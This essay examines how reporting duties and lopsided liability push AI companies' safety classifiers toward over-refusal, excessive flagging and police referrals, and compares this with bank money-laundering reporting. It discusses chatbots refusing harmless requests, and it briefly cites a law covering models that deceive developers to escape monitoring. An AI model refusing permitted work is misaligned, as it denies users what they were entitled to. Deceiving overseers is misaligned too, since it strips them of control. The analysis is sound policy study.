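# How reporting duties and liability change what AI safety classifiers flag and refuse

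## What does a safety classifier decide, and when is it too strict?

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, conversation or account is to involve harm. Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use these scores to help decide which requests to refuse, which accounts their staff should review and, rarely, which users to report to the police. The scores are sometimes wrong, so a company may act against a harmless user (a false alarm) or fail to act against a harmful one (a miss).

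Lawmakers and courts increasingly penalize AI companies for the dangers they miss. A company may be fined or sued for overlooking a dangerous user, but seldom for refusing a harmless question or reporting a harmless person. Whether this one-sided liability pushes companies to refuse, flag and report too much depends partly on which of those decisions it affects, because companies make them at different points and by different standards.

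### From a message to the police

A crime novelist or a poisoner might ask ChatGPT how much of a common pesticide would kill an adult. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse to give instructions that could help someone commit violence, so a refusal may not involve a separate classifier. Classifiers then check the model's answers and, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), automatically block those that go against its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. Some classifiers work while the answer is still appearing. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one that scores the text again after every sentence and stops the answer once the probability of harm reaches a set value, called the threshold. When a model refuses a request that it could safely have answered, researchers call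 it over-refusal.

Flagging an account is a different decision from refusing a message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse behaviour as well as content, using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. A message that seems harmless alone can form part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. An account can therefore be flagged even if no single message in it would have been refused.

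Trained staff then read the flagged exchange in context. They can dismiss it, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on access as penalties, in addition to bans, and users can appeal. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals, about one for every twenty bans. That ratio doesn't reliably show how many bans were mistaken, since a harmless user may not bother to appeal and a spammer may appeal anyway.

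The last step in this process is a referral, meaning a company's report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's staff, rather than a classifier score, decide whether to refer a case. They investigate a small subset of cases in more depth, against structured criteria, and notify the police when they see an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, even when the conversation showed clear danger. Referral therefore depended on the kind of harm as well as the company's confidence that the harm was real.

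The best-documented case in which these standards led to different decisions involves the suspect in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. The suspect killed eight people and injured about 25, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's role in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. An automated system had detected the suspect's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

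The classifier did flag the account, and OpenAI banned it, but the case fell short of the company's standard for referral to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made that standard more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed a target, a means and a time. She said the company would refer the same account if it found it today. She also promised periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. Lowering those thresholds would give staff more cases to read, whereas loosening the referral standard sends the police more of the cases that staff already read.

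The number of people who reach the last stage depends heavily on the type of harm. OpenAI made over 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In the first half of that year, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child abuse material (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). US law requires those reports. Possessing such an image is itself a crime, whereas a violent sentence usually proves little about what its author will do. Anthropic's referrals seem even rarer, but the evidence is thin. In the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two within six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

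### Counting the errors

Changing a classifier's threshold affects both kinds of error, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a base rate of 1%. A classifier catches 90 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 495 false alarms. Of the 585 messages it flags, 90 are harmful, a precision of 15%. If the company lowers the threshold, the same classifier catches 98 harmful messages but wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones.

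| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,485 |
| All flagged messages | 585 | 1,583 |
| Precision | 15% | 6% |

The change catches eight more harmful messages and adds 990 false alarms, about 124 for each extra catch. The first 90 catches came with between five and six false alarms each. Some worsening is normal, because the harmful messages not yet caught are the ones that look most like harmless ones.

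Even at the higher threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the harmless messages but still produces more false alarms than catches, because the base rate of harmful messages is low. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages had been harmful, precision at the same threshold would have been below 2%, and people who plan an attack surely make up much less than 0.1% of chatbot users.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real emails. They trained a small language model to spot phishing and spam, and it wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages. Its precision was 99% on a test set in which about half the emails were malicious. When they cut that share to 2%, which is more realistic for an inbox, precision fell to 71% with the same model and threshold. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore close to useless for predicting what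 a company's reviewers, or the police, will receive.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. *The Entanglement Wall*, a 2026 study of classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. At thresholds carried over from earlier data, the main classifiers blocked most of the harmless requests. Other classifiers blocked fewer of them but missed many harmful requests. Low false-alarm rates on an ordinary test set did not carry over to these matched requests. A toxicologist or crime novelist can therefore be refused constantly while the average user rarely is.

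### Calibration and the choice of threshold

People who complain that a company's classifier is badly calibrated usually mean that its threshold is in the wrong place. Statisticians mean something else by the word. In the strict sense, calibration is how well scores match real frequencies: among messages that score 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write the condition for a perfectly calibrated model as

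P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where ŷ is the label that the model predicts, y is the true label and p̂ is the model's confidence in its prediction. To measure the departure from this ideal, they sorted predictions into bands of similar confidence, took the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. They tested nine openly available safety classifiers. The best had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points on users' requests, and another had 11.4 on models' answers; the researchers regard anything above 10 as poor. Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. These were the models of 2024, so the numbers are history, but the definition is standard.

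Technical writers also use "calibrated" in the looser sense. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of what happens to a classifier when the model beneath it changes, uses the word for the rates of catches and false alarms at a fixed threshold and explicitly distinguishes this from the calibration of probabilities.

Bista and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 score emails for phishing and aimed to flag at most 1% of the legitimate ones. A threshold tuned on earlier emails flagged 4%. Two standard methods of recalibrating the scores left that figure unchanged, because they adjust the scores without changing how the emails rank. Moving the threshold cut false alarms to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of malicious emails caught from 94% to 88%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same procedure reduced the catch rate from 89% to 56%. GPT-4o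 had given only ten different scores across the whole collection, so no gentler setting was available.

A classifier's score can also have several thresholds, each triggering a different response. Bista and colleagues propose that at most 10% of legitimate emails go to an analyst or face anything more drastic, at most 1% go to a specialist or beyond, and at most 0.5% be blocked automatically. The more a mistake would harm the sender, the more suspicious an email must look. A chatbot company can set thresholds the same way, because a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for sending conversations to a reviewer would be indefensible for sending names to the police.

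### A lower threshold or a better classifier

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company said it was tuning the thresholds. That is quick to do, but it doesn't correct the scores, which are where the fault lies. A lower threshold catches conversations that the classifier has underrated, along with harmless ones that have the same scores.

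A better classifier separates the two groups more cleanly and can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a new image classifier. In the company's evaluation, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, so flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. OpenAI could instead have kept the number of flags steady and tried to catch more abusive images. A company can choose how to divide such an improvement between reducing flags and catching more abuse, and one that fears penalties for misses has a reason to use all of it to catch more.

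Such improvements are also harder to make than a change of threshold. OpenAI needed NCMEC's help to train and test the classifier on material from past cases. Its published results also show that averages can hide differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that, with one threshold for everybody, the main signal caught 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 84% and 90% of those in the other racial groups. They add that companies rarely publish such figures, partly because they fear criticism or even liability, though outsiders need them to judge where a threshold should be set.

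Whether a classifier is too strict depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on what happens after a flag, so an error rate alone can't show it. In the example, eight more catches may well be worth 990 extra false alarms if each false alarm takes a reviewer half a minute, but few people would accept that trade if each one sent police officers to somebody's door. A threshold is too strict when the last few catches it adds do less good than the harm done by the added false alarms, counting harm to users as well as costs to the company. One-sided liability can lead the company to leave the harm to users out of that comparison.

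### Why older reporting duties are relevant

AI companies have published too little to show whether this happens. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its 200 referrals, no count of the conversations behind them and no number of arrests or charges. The company cited two cases to show that the referrals are valuable. One involves a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days, accused of planning to kill his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received the man's questions but not ChatGPT's replies. It is still disputed whether that referral was a false alarm. OpenAI has promised a first safety report for early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates.

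Other professions have worked under reporting duties for decades. A mandated reporter is a person or company legally required to report a suspicion, such as a teacher who suspects that a parent is beating a child or a bank that sees a payment resembling money laundering. In child protection, investigators look into the report and record it as substantiated if they find enough evidence. The share of reports that are substantiated is the closest these systems have to a measure of precision, but it is imperfect because investigators can fail to find proof of abuse that took place.

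These reporters face much the same choice as an AI company. They have an uncertain suspicion, risk a penalty if they stay silent, and usually risk little if they report in good faith and are wrong. If these incentives lead to defensive reporting, where people report to avoid a penalty and not because they believe the suspicion is sound, the older records should contain signs of it. Banks resemble AI companies more closely than teachers do. A teacher judges a few dozen children she knows. Banks run software that scores enormous numbers of transactions, and staff review the alerts before the bank decides whether to file a report. A single change of threshold can therefore alter thousands of decisions at once, as it can at a chatbot company.

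## What must AI companies report, and what are they liable for?

US federal law requires AI companies to report users who share child abuse material, but not users who threaten to kill someone. Most of the newer laws cover what a chatbot must do when a user sounds suicidal, or what a developer must disclose after a serious failure of its own model. Companies can also be held liable in lawsuits for dangers that no statute required them to report.

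### Child abuse material

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires a company that has actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material to report the facts to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. If an offence seems planned or imminent, the company may report it but need not.

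The statute explicitly exempts companies from any duty to monitor users or search for abuse material, so a company that misses an image because it runs no classifier has not broken it. The fines apply to companies that know of abuse material and deliberately don't report it. For a first failure, the REPORT Act raised the maximum fine from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For repeat failures by large companies, the maximum rose from $300,000 to $1 million.

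Companies face almost no legal risk from a mistaken report, because Section 2258B gives them immunity from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. They lose that immunity only through malice, intentional misconduct or reckless disregard of a risk of injury. A reviewer who can't tell whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19 therefore has a legal reason to report it and no legal reason not to.

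That pressure begins only after somebody has seen the picture. The section gives a company no incentive to lower its classifier's threshold, or to have a classifier at all. It also doesn't define actual knowledge, so it is unclear whether a high score that no human has checked would count.

### Users who talk about suicide

State laws on companion chatbots can require a company to act on what a user says. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a company from offering such a chatbot unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notice that points to a crisis line. The law covers any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify,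 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *AB 1988* (2026).

From 1 July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish the figures. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report how many notices went to people who were not suicidal, or how many suicidal users got none. Readers therefore won't be able to tell from a high count whether a company's classifier is oversensitive or many of its users are suicidal.

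Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Showing an unnecessary notice isn't a violation, so the safest way to comply is to show the notice often. This does little harm to users, since a novelist who sees a hotline number can ignore it.

California has since added heavier duties for users under 18. The governor signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and its crisis provisions apply from July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), if a company judges that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must notify a parent through a connected account or give the child a quick way to reach 988, the national crisis line. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable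 and keep relevant records for at least three years.

Under Adam's Law, a company need not notify a parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, for instance because the parent is violent. Companies must also assess certain harms before releasing a chatbot, including a "highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights". Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. A baseless alert might conceivably count as that kind of intrusion on privacy, but a child would struggle to win a claim over a notice that the law requires.

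Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate their response when signs of crisis are repeated or severe.

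### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Clause 51 would require a chatbot to break off immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

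Unlike Adam's Law, the clause does not require the threat to be credible or imminent. To comply, a company would have to use software to check conversations for such statements. It would also have to decide how to treat jokes, song lyrics and villains' dialogue, and the clause gives it no reason to be lenient.

The bill would require chatbot companies to disclose their practices for contacting the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* had objected that no Canadian regulator could scrutinise OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account. Clause 58 responds to that objection. Each chatbot company would file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to set out "the criteria and processes, if any" by which the company decides whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted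 Police or another force about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. A company that has notified the police would also have to state how many times it did so, which forces it contacted and in what circumstances.

Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria and no notifications could report that and still comply. Clauses 48 to 58, which set out the chatbot duties, do not require a company to notify the police. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise finds a duty to publish policies and figures but no duty to report an incident. Canada already has a statute that requires internet companies to report child abuse material, and the bill refers to it by name, so the drafters clearly knew how to write such a duty.

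The government could perhaps require companies to call the police without passing another bill. Clause 52 requires companies to take any further measures that regulations prescribe for users who express suicidal or violent intentions, and its wording seems broad enough to include such calls.

Companies would have to publish their plans, leaving out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Outsiders should therefore normally see the criteria and the total number of notifications, but they won't learn how many proved baseless, because the bill does not require that figure.

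According to DLA Piper, the maximum administrative penalty is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. For the most serious offences, the maximum rises to C$20 million or 5%. A company that can show due diligence has a defence.

A company faces no specific penalty if its chatbot breaks off a harmless conversation. Clause 56 gives users a tool for reporting harmful content and failures to respond to a crisis, but not for reporting needless interruptions. Users could still complain about those to the contact person that clause 57 requires. DLA Piper quotes a rule that social media companies' safety measures must not "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the clauses on chatbots (49 to 57) contain no such rule.

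*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, argues that the fines will lead companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The prediction about monitoring follows fairly directly from clause 51, but the prediction about disclosure is weaker because the bill sets no fine for failing to notify the police. A company might still hope that a long record of referrals would help it show due diligence.

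The bill remains in the House of Commons. On 5 December 2026 the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments succeed. If the bill passes, regulations must still set the number of users above which the law covers a service, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). DLA Piper thinks the law may take years to apply in full.

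### Threats of violence in American law

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares state and federal chatbot legislation. It groups the core requirements under transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection and liability. Reporting users to the police is not one of these groups, but the comparison dates from February 2026, when lawmakers had had little time to react to Tumbler Ridge.

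Tobey and colleagues found that several of the twelve state laws extend the crisis protocol to violence against others, but these protocols mainly refer the user to a source of help. California's AB 1988, which an Assembly committee considered in April 2026, would go further. It covers any statement that, read in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The first such statement would trigger a warning. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop answering until an employee or agent of the company had read the exchange and decided what to do.

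Under AB 1988, a company's policy could include notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill would not require it to. The bill would also make false alarms somewhat expensive, because a human reviewer would have to check the exchange and document the reasons for the decision before anyone could lift a mistaken pause. Companies would then have a financial reason to want a more precise classifier.

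The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026) lists threats of violence among its "covered harms", but only where the use of a chatbot has caused them. This addresses the product's effect on people and is different from requiring a company to report a threat that a user types. None of these laws and bills would require a company to report a violent user.

The federal Stored Communications Act limits what communications companies may disclose, but it lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A user could sue a company that discloses messages without that belief. How far the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it does cover them, companies have some reason to hesitate before reporting a user, although they would rarely be liable for an honest mistake.

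### Failures of the model itself

Incident laws require developers to report on their own products. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping with an attack that kills more than 50 people. They also include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that leads to death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

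The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One user's plan to shoot a neighbour would not normally meet the definition of a reportable incident, even if the user had discussed it with a chatbot at length.

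New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

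Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure is affected. To meet the deadline, a provider may send an incomplete first report.

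The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the duty has little practical effect before then. Even then, it usually won't cover a general chatbot. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

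An unnecessary incident report takes staff time and may embarrass the developer, but an honest developer won't be fined for it. Because the report describes a model's failure, it also need not lead the police to visit a user, as a mistaken referral might.

### Lawsuits and liability bills

The California committee's analysis of AB 1988 describes a "wave of lawsuits" from families who say chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide or to a killing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

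The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* uses the company's own classifier as evidence against it, alleging that the classifier flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

If courts accept this kind of argument, a flag the company did not act on becomes evidence that it knew of the danger. A company can protect itself by acting on more of its flags. It might also flag less or keep fewer records, so the threat of a lawsuit does not always lead companies to lower their threshold for flagging.

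Families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge have also sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police. They face a legal obstacle that the Raines do not, because American courts generally impose no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence unless the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. A central question in these cases is therefore whether a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users. A court that found one would create a duty to report that legislators have so far left out of their laws.

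People affected by a classifier's false alarm are much less likely to sue than people harmed by a threat it missed. A toxicologist whose question the model refuses loses a few minutes and usually has no legal claim, unless the refusal amounts to unlawful discrimination. A person whom the company wrongly reports to the police may suffer serious harm and could allege defamation or breach of privacy, but the law commonly protects reports made in good faith.

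Bills in Congress would mostly add to companies' liability for harmful conversations their classifiers miss. The GUARD Act, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or imminent violence. It would not require companies to report users. A company could reduce its legal risk by refusing more conversations about self-harm and turning away adults whose age it could not confirm.

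In September 2026, Senate negotiators were also discussing a general duty for AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A reasonableness standard could in principle count excessive refusals against a company, but the people who bring claims will nearly always be those hurt by harmful content that a classifier missed. The draft bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so some of the state duties may not last.

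### The duties compared

| Law and status | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm | Immunity or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 2258A, in force | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual exploitation | As soon as reasonably possible | Up to $850,000, then $1 million, for a deliberate failure by a large company | None for an honest report | Good-faith immunity |
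| California SB 243, in force | User expresses suicidal thoughts | None stated for the notice; yearly count from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None | None |
| California SB 1119, crisis duties from July 2027 | Company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child | As soon as practicable for notice to a parent | Lawsuits by prosecutors, injured children or their parents | Possible if the notice endangers the child | None in the crisis provisions |
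| Canada's Bill C-34, in committee | User expresses suicidal or violent intent | Immediate interruption | Up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue; more for serious offences | None specific to interruptions | Due-diligence defence |
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | None for an honest report | None specific |
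| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None for an honest report | None specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Member states set it | None for an honest report | None specific |
| Negligence and product liability lawsuits | Death or injury | None | Damages | Rare claims for defamation or breach of privacy | Good faith often protects a report |

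## Why would one-sided penalties produce too many reports, and did they at banks?

A simple calculation shows how strongly one-sided penalties can push a company to report people who are probably harmless. American banks have reported suspicious customers under such penalties since the 1990s, so their record is a test of the calculation.

### The cheapest threshold for the company

Suppose a classifier gives a user a probability p of being dangerous, and the company must decide whether to report that user. Reporting a harmless user costs the company F, which covers staff time, lost customers and the occasional lawsuit. Leaving a dangerous user alone costs it M, which covers fines, damages and bad publicity. On average, then, a report costs (1 − p) × F and silence costs p × M. Reporting is cheaper when

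p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the company the same, it should report anyone who is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and about 99 of every 100 people right at the threshold are harmless. At 1,000 times, the threshold is about 0.1%. If good-faith immunity and cheap paperwork reduce F, the cost of a false alarm, to zero, the threshold is also zero and the company loses nothing by reporting everybody.

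The rule works only if p is a true probability. Many of the classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested were overconfident, and a company using such a classifier can only guess which score corresponds to a true probability of 1%.

A low threshold can still be right for society when we count all the harm, including harm to users and victims. Say a false alarm does $1,000 of harm in total and a miss does $100,000. The best threshold for society is then about 1%. A company that pays only $10 for each false alarm but the full $100,000 for each miss will prefer a threshold of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

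If the same company expected to pay only $1,000 for a miss, it would choose 1%, as society would, because only the ratio of the two costs matters. This could easily happen, since many victims never sue and regulators never hear of most misses. If the company had no liability for misses and cared only about money, it would report nobody. One-sided penalties therefore lead to too many reports only if they make misses too expensive for the company relative to false alarms.

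### Vague standards and the incentive not to look

Companies often don't know exactly what the law requires. Craswell and Calfee argued in 1986 that such uncertainty can make people more careful than the law is meant to make them. Suppose a statute requires "reasonable" reporting and the average judge would accept a threshold of 2%. A company that chooses 2% may lose half its cases, because some judges are stricter than average. If a threshold of 1% would cut that risk to one case in ten, the company will probably choose 1%, even if the added reports do more harm than good.

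Too much uncertainty can instead lead to too little compliance. When verdicts are so unpredictable that extra care hardly changes them, the care isn't worth its cost. Over-compliance is most likely when a little more caution greatly reduces the risk of liability.

Vague standards also weaken a common argument for very high fines. Economists often recommend a fine of ten times the harm if the authorities catch only one offence in ten. But if a vague standard already makes companies over-cautious, the right multiple may be much smaller, possibly even less than one.

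Banking shows how a vague expectation can come to be treated as a requirement. In October 2000 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, suggested as a "general rule of thumb" that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. People gradually came to treat this suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after every report, according to guidance that FinCEN (2025) issued with four other regulators, which corrected that impression.

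A law that applies only to companies with actual knowledge, like the American rule on child abuse material, can discourage companies from looking. A company faces no penalty for missing a case until somebody there has seen it, so it has reason to avoid looking and to report almost everything it happens to see. The public could get too little detection and too many weak reports at the same time.

A bank must report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. It must also run a programme designed to detect such transactions. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence, and banks are under pressure both to look for suspicious transactions and to report them.

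### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) presents what he describes as the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. It shows how fines could lead banks to raise so many false alarms that their reports are ignored, like the boy's warnings in the fable.

American banks file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a customer of laundering money or another financial crime. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but they don't fine it for reporting an honest customer. One such report wrongly implicated Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

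In the model, each transaction is either laundering or legitimate. A bank that pays to monitor the transaction gets a high or low signal, which is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report. Investigators see only whether the bank filed, not the signal, and they use that to decide how hard to investigate. If they prove laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

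For illustration, suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. It will be high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080 transactions, investigators know where to look, because about 8% of the reported transactions involve laundering, compared with about 0.1% of the unreported ones.

A low signal still leaves the bank with some risk. It will report a low-signal transaction if

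probability of laundering × probability of discovery × fine > cost of filing.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, 1% of which involve laundering. Monitoring costs $1 per transaction, filing a report costs $100, and investigators discover 5% of the laundering that the bank fails to report. Once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds about $1.8 million, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction. Investigators are then no better informed than if they had received no reports, because only 1% of the reports involve laundering.

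A very low fine is just as unhelpful. Below about $26,000, the bank would rather pay an occasional fine than monitor anything.

| Fine for a miss | What the bank does | Reports | Share that involve laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $26,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | – |
| About $26,000 to $1.8 million | Reports only high signals | 1,080 | 8% |
| Above about $1.8 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% |

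The example keeps the discovery rate at 5%, whereas in Takáts's model the government adjusts its investigations to the reports it receives. He similarly concludes that, as fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they began. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because it has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts finds that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm. Governments investigate harmful crimes harder, so a bank that misses a case is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report. Takáts therefore suspects that Congress was wrong to raise fines in the Patriot Act, the security law passed after the attacks of September 2001.

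He recommends lower fines, or a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record. He also proposes a fee for each report, so that banks pay for the attention it takes away from other reports. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing and raise the fine at which the bank reports everything from $1.8 million to $3.6 million. The government could return the revenue to the industry as a whole and keep the incentive.

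Without a fee, if filing costs a bank far less than monitoring, any fine high enough to make it monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts warned that technology would probably make filing cheaper. The warning applies more strongly to an AI company, whose own models could draft a report in seconds.

His result depends heavily on the assumption that a report contains only a "yes". If the bank could attach a reliable probability, investigators could start with the most suspicious transactions, and the other 8,920 reports would do much less damage. A chatbot company could in principle send the police a score and the entire conversation, but the score would have to be well calibrated and the record complete. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says the record in his client's case was incomplete.

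### The American record up to 2004

Takáts compared the model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for laundering offences, including those that individuals paid, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for unfiled reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Deposit-taking banks also filed more reports, with the annual total growing by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004.

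Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of money laundered stayed roughly constant. The rise in reports and fall in prosecutions match what the model predicts when fines are too high.

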